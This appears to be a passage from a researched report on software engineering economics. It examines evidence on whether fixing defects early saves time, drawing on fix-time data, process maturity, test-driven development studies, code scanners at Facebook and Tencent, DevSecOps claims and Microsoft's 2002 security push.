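Responses to the study have been mixed. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) compares it with Boehm's work and concludes that how much the cost of a late fix rises depends on the process and the kind of system. The paper predicts the largest rise where a requirements error has become part of the architecture, a contract or deployed data, but states that this is a judgement. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks software mathematically, still presents the ratio of 60 to 100 from IBM's training institute as a documented finding. *Early-Stage Quality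 Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) also relies on the older multipliers, but treats their application to data labelling as a hypothesis that needs testing.

### A large avionics project

The software researcher Derek Jones (not the Jones of *Software Quality Metrics*) did the closest thing to a second test. Jones used the data behind the 2018 SEI report and concentrated on the project with the most logged fixes, which produced avionics software. Nichols and colleagues list it as having a team of 48, lasting six years, and adding or changing nearly 800,000 lines of code. It is much closer to the systems on Boehm's steep line than the typical project among the 171 is.

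In an August 2020 post on the blog Shape of Code, Jones analysed 7,503 fixes from this project. Developers made 72 per cent of them in under ten minutes. The number of stages between a mistake and its fix accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in fix times. Adding who made the fix raised that to 14 per cent, and the slowest people took about twice as long as the fastest. Jones concluded that later fixes take slightly longer, but differences between people matter more.

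The following year, in Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones fitted a simpler curve to about 7,000 defects:

fix time ≈ c × √d

Here d is the number of stages between introducing a defect and finding it, and c is a constant. A defect found four stages after it was introduced takes twice as long to fix as one found after one stage. The project had about six main stages, so the largest distance is five stages and the largest ratio of fix times is about 2.2. Jones had to decide which main stage each review belonged to, and assumed that all neighbouring stages are equally far apart. Other choices might change the shape of the curve, though Jones thought they would probably not remove the upward trend.

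Average fix time can rise steeply with delay even when the share of explained variation is small, because individual fix times can vary widely around the average. Across the avionics company's five projects, coding defects took an average of 4.9 minutes to fix in code review and 21.4 minutes in unit test, more than four times as long, although the two stages are neighbours. Those times cover only the work on individual defects and exclude the rest of the review, which may be why the gap is so much wider than the one Menzies and colleagues found between the same two stages, where the times were 10 and 12 minutes.

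Jones also gives cases where early detection may cost more than it saves. Customers may refuse to read a requirements document but happily try a running program, and some coding mistakes show up only in integration testing.

### After release

The surveyed engineers most strongly endorsed a rule about errors found in production, but the 171 projects supplied no data from after release. Menzies and colleagues answer that every earlier report of the effect also showed a large rise in fix costs before delivery. If that rise is absent, they see little reason to expect one after release.

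This is evidence against a smooth exponential rise in the cost of fixes, but the cost could still jump at release, when a fix starts to involve customers, support staff and distributing an update. In reply to a reader, Jones noted that fixing software inside a device without a suitable network connection suddenly becomes extremely expensive, because customers have to send the device back or someone has to visit them. For a web service, the jump might be close to zero.

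Direct measurements are scarce. For one company's 16 projects, the 2018 SEI report includes only two fixes made after release. They took 100 and 422 minutes, compared with an average of 18 minutes for defects found in unit test. Two fixes are too few to support an estimate, and developers may have logged only those for serious defects.

Chen, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) studied far more cases in *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, about 17,000 bug reports from 20 open-source Apache Software Foundation systems, but they measured something different. They called a bug dormant if users or developers reported it only after the next version had come out. Dormant bugs took a median of 5 days from report to fix, against 8 for the others, which looks like the reverse of the delayed issue effect. However, the fixes for dormant bugs were larger, with a median of 19 changed lines against 10, and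 the developers who made them were much more experienced, with a median of 748 earlier contributions against 278.

A project that immediately assigns a bug to its best people can fix it in fewer days but with more effort. Dormant bugs also more often involved rare cases and faulty control flow, so the delay may not have made their fixes any larger. Since both groups contain bugs reported against released versions, the comparison cannot show how much effort it would have taken to fix them before release.

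## Process maturity and test-first development, measured against schedule

Two field studies examined quality and development time in the same projects, which makes them better evidence about delivery speed than repair times for individual defects, which cannot show when a product ships. One followed a firm that spent 12 years making its development more disciplined, where greater discipline was associated with shorter projects. The other followed four teams at IBM and Microsoft that adopted test-driven development, in which programmers write automated tests before the code. Managers of those teams thought the tests had lengthened development.

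### Twelve years at one firm

In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 software products from a large IT firm. They measured the firm's process maturity on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a five-level scale from the Software Engineering Institute. An organisation at level 1 largely improvises, while one at level 5 measures its processes and keeps improving them.

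*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier conference version, describes the setting. Between 1984 and 1996, the firm wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a system that plans the supply of materials. Customers tested the products before accepting them. This testing was a release gate, so defects the firm missed could delay acceptance.

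The analysis separates two paths from maturity to time. Maturity adds work directly, since people have to carry out the extra procedures. It also raises quality, which removes rework. Leaving out the error terms, the equations are

ln(quality) = a₀ + a₁ ln(maturity) + a₂ ln(size) + a₃ ln(complexity)

ln(cycle time) = b₀ + b₁ ln(quality) + b₂ ln(maturity) + b₃ ln(size) + b₄ ln(ambiguity of requirements)

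A third equation, for effort, has the same form as the one for cycle time. Because the equations use logarithms, each coefficient gives the percentage change associated with a 1 per cent change in its factor. A 1 per cent rise in maturity therefore changes cycle time by b₂ per cent directly and by a₁ × b₁ per cent through quality.

In the 1998 version, a 1 per cent gain in quality was associated with 0.45 per cent less cycle time and 0.61 per cent less effort. If quality doubled while maturity, size and ambiguity stayed the same, effort would fall by about a third and cycle time by about 27 per cent, which would shorten a 12-month project to just under nine months.

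Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, quote the remaining coefficient from the same research: a 1 per cent gain in maturity went with a 1.589 per cent gain in quality. Multiplying the figures gives the path through quality:

cycle time: 1.589 × 0.45 ≈ 0.7 per cent less

effort: 1.589 × 0.61 ≈ 1.0 per cent less

These figures are approximate because they multiply coefficients from different publications. In the 2000 paper, Harter and colleagues found that the savings outweighed the work that maturity added, so more mature processes were associated with lower cycle time and effort overall. The net gains must be smaller than 0.7 and 1.0 per cent, because the added work offsets part of the savings.

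Higher quality was also associated with lower costs in seven of nine supporting activities outside the firm's development team, including quality assurance, computer operations and management. Harter and colleagues found larger marginal savings in these activities than in development itself. Management costs fell considerably because fewer problems needed the attention of senior people, whose time is expensive.

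### Doubts about the coefficients

Studying a single firm removes differences between firms, but other things changed as this firm's processes matured. Its programmers were presumably getting to know the system, and computers and tools were improving. The equations have no term for the year or for staff skill, so the estimated effects of maturity and quality may include some of that progress.

Another difficulty is that complexity appears in the equation for quality but not in those for cycle time and effort. Complex products probably have more defects and also take longer to design, even if nobody makes a mistake, so the coefficient on quality may include some of that extra design time. Harter and colleagues got similar results when they re-estimated the equations with a two-stage method that can correct for bias. However, the method needs a factor that affects cycle time only through quality,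 and the only candidate in these equations is complexity.

The quality measure may also depend on how long testing lasts, because it counts defects found before the customer accepted the product. Longer testing usually finds more defects, so a thoroughly tested product could look both worse and slower than one tested in a hurry.

Evidence from other firms is mixed. Agrawal and Chari cite a report that Motorola's cycle time was about eight times faster at level 5 than at level 1, but also a study that found no significant relation between process improvement and development cost. Their own data come from 37 projects at four organisations, all at level 5. Of the factors they examined, only software size significantly affected effort, cycle time and defects. Their models predicted effort and cycle time to within about 12 per cent on average. They concluded that some of the biggest benefits of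 maturity come from making projects more predictable. Predictable release dates are valuable even if they are no earlier. But because every project was at level 5, the study cannot show that maturity made the projects more predictable.

### Four teams that wrote tests early

A programmer using test-driven development writes a small test, runs it to see it fail, writes enough code to make it pass, and repeats the cycle every few minutes. In *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, Aranda (2012) reviews a field study of the same name that Nachiappan Nagappan and three colleagues published in 2008. One team at IBM and three at Microsoft had 40 to 90 per cent fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release than similar projects that did not use the method. Initial development took an estimated 15 to 35 per cent longer.

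According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), each comparison team worked on the same product as the test-driven team, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew during development that researchers would study them, so they had no reason to work differently because of the study.

The projects compared at IBM were less closely matched. *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice* (Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, 2007) compares an earlier driver project with the first release from a team that wrote drivers for shop equipment such as cash drawers and receipt printers. The team also worked from detailed designs and ran all its tests automatically every day, which may partly explain its lower defect density. Of the 11 developers who answered a survey, only three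 wrote their tests before the code. Seven wrote them alongside it, and one wrote them after finishing about half of the code. The IBM result is therefore better evidence for early automated testing than for writing tests first.

The teams' managers estimated the rise in development time subjectively, by imagining how long the same work would have taken without the tests. Such judgements can be far off, as METR's trial of AI tools showed. The IBM team kept no time records. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, an early report on the project, Maximilien and Williams described the effect on productivity as minimal and noted that the project finished on time. The later study reported a 15 to 20 per cent increase in development time for IBM.

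Later citations of the study tend to omit that managers estimated the increase. *TDFlow* (2025), for example, repeats the figure of "up to 35%" as a finding. It proposes to offset the extra time by having language models write code that passes tests written by people.

The same extra effort can delay a large team much less than a small one. Sanchez and colleagues list 24 person-months of development for the two-person Windows team and 46 for the 12-person team at MSN, Microsoft's internet service. If the managers' percentages apply to those totals, the tests added roughly five to six person-months for each team. If everyone worked full time, that is two and a half to three months for the Windows team and about two weeks for the MSN team.

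### Counting the first build or the whole cycle

The two field studies can both be right because they measure different stages of work. Cycle time at the IT firm includes testing and the resulting repairs, where better quality saves time. The managers at IBM and Microsoft estimated the time for initial development, when programmers spend time on tests but see little of the benefit. The practices also differ, since process maturity covers far more than unit tests.

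A version of the break-even rule shows how much repair work would have to follow the first build for the tests to pay for themselves. Let B be the length of the first build without early tests and R the time the team would then spend on repairs. If the tests lengthen the build by a fraction i and reduce repairs by a fraction d, they save time overall when

R × d > B × i, or R/B > i/d

In the table, repair time is assumed to fall in proportion to defect density. The defect figures come from a summary of the study's results in *Study on benefits of TDD*.

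| Team | Fall in defect density | Estimated rise in build time | Repairs needed to break even, as a share of the original build |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 39% | 15–20% | 38–51% |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% | 25–35% | 40–56% |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% | 15% | 20% |

The fourth team, which worked on Visual Studio, had 91 per cent fewer defects than its comparison team. If repair time fell by the same proportion, a team would recover even a 35 per cent increase in build time as long as repairs would otherwise have taken about 38 per cent as long as the build.

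These thresholds are plausible for a project with a long period of testing and repair, but the study does not report how long repairs took. The defects in the table were found before release, so some of the saving probably came before release too. According to InfoQ, the teams thought lower maintenance costs made up for the extra time, and maintenance comes mostly after release.

The developers at IBM seem less convinced. Sanchez and colleagues asked them how much time writing unit tests added over the whole life of the product, including time spent fixing defects found in testing and in the field. Of the ten who answered, one thought the tests added no time, four put the increase at up to 20 per cent, and five put it above 20 per cent. Read literally, these answers mean that the tests took more time than they later saved. But some developers may have reported only the hours they spent writing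 tests, and the paper itself describes the question that way.

Sanchez and colleagues still argue that better quality can justify a moderate loss of productivity. That may be true for IBM's customers, who lose money when a checkout fails, but it doesn't show that better quality speeds up delivery.

The same team issued ten releases between late 2002 and late 2006, while the product grew from about 41,000 to 114,000 lines of code and the code became only slightly more complex. Developers reported spending at most one to three hours a week maintaining old tests, and one tester said that repairs to these drivers seldom broke anything else, unlike repairs to similar products. All of this should help a team keep up its pace, but the study has no comparison team over those years, so it cannot show whether the tests made later releases faster.

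### Experiments on the same tasks

Controlled experiments can measure time properly, although on much smaller programs. Sanchez and colleagues summarise several that included working programmers.

| Participants | Task | Effect of test-first work on time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 professionals at three companies, in pairs | Program to score a bowling game | 16% more time |
| 14 professionals in Canada | Two small applications, 90–100 minutes on average | Little or no difference in productivity |
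| 28 professionals in Spain | Two tasks of about five hours | More time |

In the bowling experiment, the test-first pairs also passed 18 per cent more of the researchers' tests. But most pairs in the other group wrote no worthwhile automated tests, although the researchers had told them to. The test-first pairs may therefore have taken 16 per cent longer because they wrote tests at all, not because they wrote them first. Results varied widely from pair to pair.

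Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, removed that imbalance. They ran 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Everyone worked in short cycles and wrote tests, either before or after each small piece of code. The researchers then ran their own hidden tests on each program and measured the share it passed. Programs written test-last did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* pooled earlier experiments and found a slight advantage for test-first work among beginners. Together, the results suggest that the order of testing and coding makes little difference to quality for people new to test-driven development.

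Santos and colleagues did not measure time as an outcome, but they gave each participant two and a half hours per task. A method that slowed people down considerably would have left more features unfinished, causing more of the hidden tests to fail. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence against a large difference in speed, unless better code in one group made up for slower work.

They also suggest why field studies look more favourable. Of 36 earlier studies they collected, most compared test-driven development with a "waterfall" approach, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it. The benefit may come from working in short cycles, which the test-last groups in the new experiments also did. But the 12 experiments may also have missed advantages that take months to appear, since participants did only an afternoon's work and none had used the method before. The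 longer studies tended to report better results.

### Able teams may choose good methods

The Microsoft teams chose to use test-driven development, and nobody monitored or enforced it. Aranda considers the study one of the stronger ones on the subject but leaves open whether the method would have worked as well if it had been required. Teams that volunteer for a demanding method may already be more careful or more skilled than other teams. The Windows team had two people, so one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference in defects.

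This bias could inflate the fall in defect density, because that result comes from comparing teams that may differ in skill. The rise in development time comes from managers estimating how long their own teams would have taken without the method. Differences in skill do not distort those estimates in the same way, but managers' enthusiasm for the method, or annoyance with it, could.

At the IT firm, the organisation made the choice, and the comparison is between its own products. Skill could still matter if the firm hired better people as its processes matured, or if its best programmers worked on particular products. Agrawal and Chari included supervisors' ratings of their teams' abilities and found no significant effect on time, effort or defects. That is mildly reassuring, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 37 projects at four highly organised firms.

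### Quality and productivity in logged data

Shrikanth and colleagues avoided one source of bias, because all the developers on the training course wrote the same programs. However, their test of whether quality goes with productivity compared the number of defects a developer made in design and coding with the number found in testing, and did not use time. The median correlation was 0.6, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

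Some correlation between the two counts is almost inevitable, because most defects that surface in testing are among those the developer made in design and coding. The result shows that people who make more mistakes have more left to correct in testing, but not that they finish later. The data therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that early quality work brings delivery on time.

They also ran a test that does use time, comparing coding defects with the number of lines a developer wrote per hour, and found a correlation of zero. Fast programmers made neither more nor fewer mistakes than slow ones. But the hours cover only coding, so a careful developer who saved an hour of repairs in testing would look no more productive.

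A much smaller study of a similar course addresses the question more directly. Abrahamsson and Kautz (2002), in *The Personal Software Process*, followed 17 students at Copenhagen Business School through eight programming assignments. In the last three, the students reviewed their designs and code before testing. The reviews took 10 per cent of their effort and caught 27 per cent of the defects, and testing time fell by half. The students were also gaining practice, so the reviews may not explain the whole reduction. Even if they do, the time saved in testing makes up for the time spent on reviews only if testing had previously taken at least a fifth of the total effort.

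## Code scanners moved earlier at Facebook and in 35 industrial projects

Most of the effort in a review is the time people spend reading. A static analyser, or scanner, can check code early without a human reader, so the effort shifts to deciding which of its warnings are real.

The simplest scanners, called linters, look for fixed patterns such as a call to an outdated function. More advanced ones trace how values move through a program. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One line used a value that could be missing, but the cause was several function calls away. Facebook's scanner, Infer, found the bug by following the chain of calls.

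A scanner cannot try every input, so it works on a simplified version of the program. It may therefore raise a false alarm by reporting a failure along a path the real program can never take. Firms could tune scanners to report only near-certain bugs, but the scanners would then miss more real ones.

### What a false alarm costs

At the Chinese technology company Tencent, a scanner checks every change that developers submit, and people must review its alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms about three common types of bug in Tencent's advertising software. Of these, 328 (76 per cent) were false. The researchers estimate that the real share of false alarms is above 90 per cent, because they had to discard many with incomplete records.

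Five developers and reviewers told them that inspecting an alarm takes about ten minutes. If the first person dismisses it, a second person checks it again. A real alarm therefore takes about 10 minutes and a false one about 20, which gives

(328 × 20 + 105 × 10) ÷ 105 ≈ 72 minutes per real bug

That figure excludes the time needed to repair the bug. If 90 per cent of alarms are false, it rises to 190 minutes. These numbers are rough because they come from five people's estimates.

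In the break-even rule, this time counts as effort spent on the check. At 72 minutes per real bug, Tencent's scanner saves effort only if a late fix takes at least 72 minutes longer than an early one. Seventy-two minutes is far more than the median time to remove a defect in the 171 projects.

Language models may reduce this inspection time. The best method that Du and colleagues tested combines a language model with program analysis. It removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms, in about a minute or less per alarm, but it also dismissed 12 to 25 per cent of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, the model that kept the most real bugs, reviewers would have about 20 false alarms and 92 real bugs left to inspect. Inspection time would fall to about 14 minutes per real bug, but 13 real bugs would be missed. Newer models may remove more false alarms and dismiss fewer real bugs.

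### Thirty-five projects with scanners

A scanner can run in the programmer's editor, before a review, when the code is compiled, on each proposed change, during the build or overnight on the whole code base. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) compared three organisations that ran scanners at different points. Their 35 projects all used the Team Software Process, and the data come from the same research as the 2018 SEI report.

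| Organisation | Projects | When the scanner ran | Scanner's yield | Yield of inspection by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 5 | Around the developer's own code review | 14% | 68% |
| Business intelligence | 16 | Mainly at compilation | About 10% | 65% |
| Design automation | 14 | During the build, before system test | 38% | 37% |

Since every project used a scanner, Nichols had no group without one and estimated that case with a model. The model treats development as a tank that fills with defects, followed by a series of filters. At each filter,

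defects left = defects entering × (1 − yield)

effort = time to run the check + defects found × average fix time

Nichols modeled removing the scanner by lowering the yield (the share of defects caught) at that point. The extra defects then pass to later checks, which catch their usual share, and each fix takes as long as it usually does at that check.

At the business-intelligence firm, the scanners reduced escapes by an estimated 11 per cent and made almost no difference to effort. At the design-automation firm, the estimated density of defects left after testing fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines. Nichols concludes that scanners reduced both escapes and total development effort.

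The fall at the design-automation firm follows almost directly from the scanner's yield, since 1.9 less 38 per cent is 1.18. This assumes that tests catch the same share of the bugs that reach them with or without the scanner. The true fall was smaller if tests are especially good at exposing the kinds of bug that scanners find, and larger if they tend to miss them.

In the model of the avionics firm, developers who review their own code without the scanner find nothing. In practice they would presumably find some problems, so the estimated benefit of the scanner is probably too high for that firm.

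The estimates also leave out licences, training and the effect of false alarms. False alarms matter because developers who resisted scanners usually complained that the tools produced too many warnings and slowed them down. At the business-intelligence firm, teams on the projects with the most scanner finds reviewed a median of 165 lines an hour, compared with 359 on the other projects. The slower teams may have been more careful, or they may have spent the extra time on warnings. But developers often said that scanners let them concentrate on other kinds of mistake during inspections.

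None of the three organisations had worked out for itself whether its scanner was worth using. Nichols's model covers hours of work and does not estimate whether any project finished earlier.

### Three firms, three sets of fix times

The average fix times in these projects differ more between firms than between most stages. The table gives them in hours per defect.

| Stage of the fix | Avionics | Business intelligence | Design automation |
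|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Code inspection | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Unit test | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Build and integration test | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| System test | 3.94 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A fix in system test took 44 times as long as one in code review at the avionics firm, but only 1.7 times as long at the other two. No single ratio fits all three. They all used the same development method, so that doesn't explain the gap, but project size might. The avionics projects each added or changed between 84,000 and 797,000 lines of code, while the largest project with a recorded size at the other firms came to about 66,000. An effect of size would fit the steep and flat lines on Boehm's chart, but three firms are too few to establish one.

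Even the avionics firm should not use 44 to decide whether its scanner pays. Most defects that slip past the scanner never get as far as system test. On the firm's average yields, compilation and inspection would catch about 70 per cent of them, unit and integration tests another 21 per cent, and system test only 1.5 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent would reach users. Weighting the fix times by these shares gives

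average later fix ≈ 0.24 hours, or 14 minutes

The early fix takes about 5 minutes, so the scanner saves 9 minutes per defect and the effective ratio is 2.7. Reviewing one false alarm at Tencent's pace would cancel that saving. If each defect that reaches users took as long to fix as one found in system test, the saving would rise to about 26 minutes, somewhat more than the time spent on one false alarm.

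The same calculation gives no saving in repair time for the design-automation firm. Its developers took 0.22 hours to fix a defect that the scanner found. A defect not caught then would later take 0.22 hours on average too, partly because of the assumption that the firm would never find more than a third of them. The scanner therefore seems to have improved the firm's software for about the same effort.

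### The same scanner overnight and in code review

After Facebook changed when its code scanner reported problems, developers responded to the reports very differently. The Infer team first ran the scanner every night on the entire codebase of Facebook's Android app. They reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms.

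The team then moved Infer to code review, where it posted comments on each proposed change. After the move, developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the reported issues. According to Distefano and colleagues, the analysis and its rate of false alarms did not change.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons. First, someone who receives a report about old code has to put aside the current problem and recall a different one, which takes time. During code review, the developer is already thinking about the code. Second, an overnight report may reach someone who has never worked on the faulty code, and the person who wrote that code may have left the company. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches the right person.

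Late reports also compete with engineers' other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where important alerts get lost among trivial ones. Engineers may spend hours investigating an alert that turns out to be noise.

The move to code review also changed which bugs Infer reported. The overnight run covered problems anywhere in the existing code, while in code review Infer normally reports only those that a change introduces. A busy developer has some reason to leave an old bug alone, because it may have sat in the app for years without bothering anyone, whereas a new one is in unfinished work that a colleague is about to read. The experiment therefore supports reporting bugs in new code as it arrives, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from timing alone.

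The first trial was also small, but developers have since fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer reported before the code went live. Some of those may have been false alarms that developers silenced by rewriting harmless code. Facebook counts an issue as fixed when a code change makes the report disappear, and it does not claim to know what share of reports are real.

Moving the scanner earlier raised its yield, in the terms of the break-even rule, because a scanner removes no defects if everyone ignores its reports. This benefit does not depend on late fixes costing more than early ones, so it could exist even where the cost-escalation ratio is close to 1. Facebook did not publish repair times for the two arrangements or say whether its apps shipped sooner.

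An early scan also has to be quick. Infer's developers aim for 15 to 20 minutes per change, including build time. A scan of a whole app can take more than an hour, by which time a human reviewer may have finished. If the scan ends before the reviewer starts, it doesn't delay the change.

For security bugs, Facebook uses a second scanner, Zoncolan, which processes more than 100 million lines of website code in under 30 minutes. It sends warnings about new changes to the security engineer on call, who comments when necessary. Facebook can tolerate more false alarms this way because a few specialists screen them first. Zoncolan detected 43.3 per cent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders seeking rewards. Most firms don't have such a good measure of yield, although it excludes severe bugs that nobody has noticed.

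### How papers argue for shift-left security

Many firms now use DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work together to release small, frequent changes through an automated pipeline. DevSecOps adds security checks, including scanners, to the pipeline. Its supporters usually claim that fixing vulnerabilities earlier is cheaper and that the checks do not slow releases. Recent papers often repeat both claims from other sources.

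In *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture*, Agarwal and Ranjan (2026) state, without giving a source, that a vulnerability can cost 10 to 100 times more to fix after deployment than during coding. They also report 30 per cent fewer security incidents at one company and 40 per cent fewer vulnerabilities after release at another. Both figures come from a web page by Practical DevSecOps, a firm that sells training in the subject. The literature review describes the two companies as that firm's case studies, but the results section describes them as adopters of the paper's own framework. Agarwal and Ranjan also say that most teams kept build times acceptable, but they don't give any times.

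The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) repeats the principle that early security fixes are "substantially cheaper", citing *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021). The cited paper reviewed 54 studies (Wienczkowski says 51) to find out what makes DevSecOps hard to adopt and what might help. Its research questions do not cover the cost of fixes, and it concludes that balancing speed with security remains a significant problem.

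Official guidance is another common source. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that earlier security work generally takes less effort and money for the same level of protection. It also quotes a statement that DevSecOps reduces vulnerabilities "without slowing down code production and releases". *Resilient Cloud cluster with DevSecOps security model* (2024) makes the same claim in nearly the same words. *Continuous risk assessment in secure DevOps* (2024) takes its argument that early work prevents costly rewrites from a 2023 text advocating shift-left. The advice may be sound, but its repetition in three papers should not be counted as three separate observations.

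Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, at least describes first-hand experience of leading several cloud products through a pilot of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. The team wanted to avoid running a separate operating system just for its vulnerability scanner, so it changed how it deployed the scanner. Teuscher reports that this early decision eliminated a lot of later compliance work, but doesn't say how many hours it saved. The decision was also about architecture, and Boehm's data give better grounds for expecting a return from architectural decisions than from scanning code.

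### What recent studies measure instead

Research from 2024 to 2026 has produced little direct evidence on delivery time. Much of it records what developers think of code scanners. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers and found that more than two-thirds mentioned false alarms as a problem. Other complaints included unreadable output, long setup and interrupted work. Some papers suggested that developers gradually stopped using their scanners. The review counts how many papers mention each problem, so it does not measure how many hours developers lost.

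For the thesis *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, Wadhams (2024) built a system that turned scanner warnings into entries in one organisation's issue tracker. Developers said it made them more willing to use the scanner. But Facebook's team had also assigned issues to suitable people, and almost nobody fixed them. For *Automated Security Findings Management* (2024), researchers collected four weeks of baseline data before introducing a tool for handling security reports, then interviewed the teams every two weeks about whether they found it useful.

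Too many warnings can make people stop responding to any of them, which engineers call alert fatigue. In *The potential of LLM-generated reports in DevSecOps*, Lykousas, Argyropoulos and Casino (2024) tried to counter it by having language models explain the consequences of leaked passwords. Of 23 engineers, 16 felt motivated or very motivated by the reports from one model, Llama 3. The researchers did not observe whether anyone fixed a leak sooner. The models also made up the financial losses in their reports, which could deepen the distrust of people who already doubt warnings.

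Other studies come closer to measuring delay. *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025) followed a team that added scans to its pipeline that automatically attack the running program. Team members valued the scans but found them complex to manage and the reports hard to interpret. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) timed several scanners on a laptop because teams may switch off a slow one. But when a check can block a change, the scan's running time is only part of the delay.

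Suppose every scan takes 15 minutes and one change in ten raises a false alarm. Clearing the alarm takes 20 minutes of work, but the second reviewer is busy and the change waits four hours. The work averages 2 minutes per change, while the average delay is

15 + 0.1 × 240 = 39 minutes

Tencent's minutes per alarm measure the time spent working on each alarm, so they could greatly understate the delay in shipping a change. A firm could measure that delay by letting the scanner block a random half of its changes and only comment on the other half, then comparing how long each group took to ship and how many defects got through in each.

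## Microsoft's 2002 security push and its release dates

Few of the studies discussed so far recorded when a product shipped. Microsoft's security push of 2002 is a single case, but its planned and actual release dates are public. Early that year the company stopped developing Windows for about two months so that its engineers could look for vulnerabilities.

### Worms, a memo and a halt

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. A worm is a program that spreads by itself between computers, and Code Red got in through the web server supplied with Windows. Another worm, Nimda, hit Windows the same year. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, announced an initiative called Trustworthy Computing in a memo to all employees. He told them to "choose security" if they had to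 choose between adding features and resolving security problems, as eWeek later quoted.

Microsoft planned the Windows security push before the memo. Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, described the planning in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In late 2001, the team building part of .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, stopped all other work until it was satisfied with the product's security. In December, Lipner's group planned the same for Windows, which had far more people and much older code. About four instructors trained 8,500 of the Windows staff in the last week of January 2002.

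From 1 February everyone worked only on security. They started with threat modelling, which means listing what the software must protect, how an attacker could reach it and what would stop the attack. They then reviewed code, tried to break into the product, and looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. Gates wrote in *Gates Memo* that half of the bugs found in the push came from threat analysis. Threat modelling needs a design but no finished code, so the teams could have done much of it years earlier.

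Cherry (2002), in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, reported that Microsoft planned to suspend coding for one month. In a July 2002 email to customers, which a reader copied to the Linux mailing list KCLUG, Gates wrote that the halt had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, explained that most of that was the cost of not writing code. Two months for 8,500 people is about 1,400 person-years, so $100 million comes to roughly $70,000 per person-year. That is plausible for salaries but leaves little room for overheads, let alone for sales lost because products shipped later.

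By the end of March developers had only started to fix the vulnerabilities they had found, and they made and tested most of the changes after the halt, during normal development. Gates put the investment in Windows security for all of 2002 at more than $200 million. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products held security pushes of one to two months each between March and July.

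### Three release dates

The table compares earlier targets with what happened. "Longhorn" was the code name for the next Windows, later sold as Windows Vista.

| Product | Earlier target | Outcome | Other reported causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 | First half of 2002 | Finished March 2003 | Performance tuning, work on .NET |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 | 2003 | Finished August 2004 | None apart from security |
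| Longhorn | 2003 | Planned in 2006 for November 2006 (large businesses) and early 2007 (consumers) | Growing scope, tangled code, a restart in 2004 |

Windows Server 2003 was already late when the push began. Microsoft had first meant to ship it by the end of 2001, but then decided to space its release out from that of Windows XP, according to a manager quoted in AccessWDUN's *Microsoft to delay server software* (2002). At the end of February 2002, during the halt, Microsoft moved the release from the first half of the year to the second. Galli's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again* (2002) reported the company's warning that its new procedures "may lengthen the delivery schedule in the short term". Microsoft postponed the product again in November, which BetaNews' *Microsoft Delays .NET Server, Ships 'Everett' Final Beta* (2002) counted as the third delay since testing began.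 The finished code went to manufacturing on 28 March 2003, according to Rodriguez's *Windows Server 2003 SP1 and X64 Editions*.

That was about nine months after the last target set before the push. The halt accounts for two of those months if the whole project had to wait for it, and the repairs must have taken some of the rest. But the same manager said the February delay was mainly for tuning performance, and an analyst named Bittman told Computerworld that Microsoft was also having trouble building .NET into its products. So nine months is closer to an upper limit on the delay the push caused than to an estimate of it.

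Service Pack 2 was a free update to Windows XP, which had gone on sale in October 2001, before the push. Bekker (2004) reported in *Windows XP SP2 Released to Manufacturing* that Microsoft decided in autumn 2003 to add major security features to the update. Todd Wanke, who ran the project, expected it to take three months, but it took more than a year. He recalled in an interview for the series *Programming Windows* that the first idea was just to switch on the firewall and ship.

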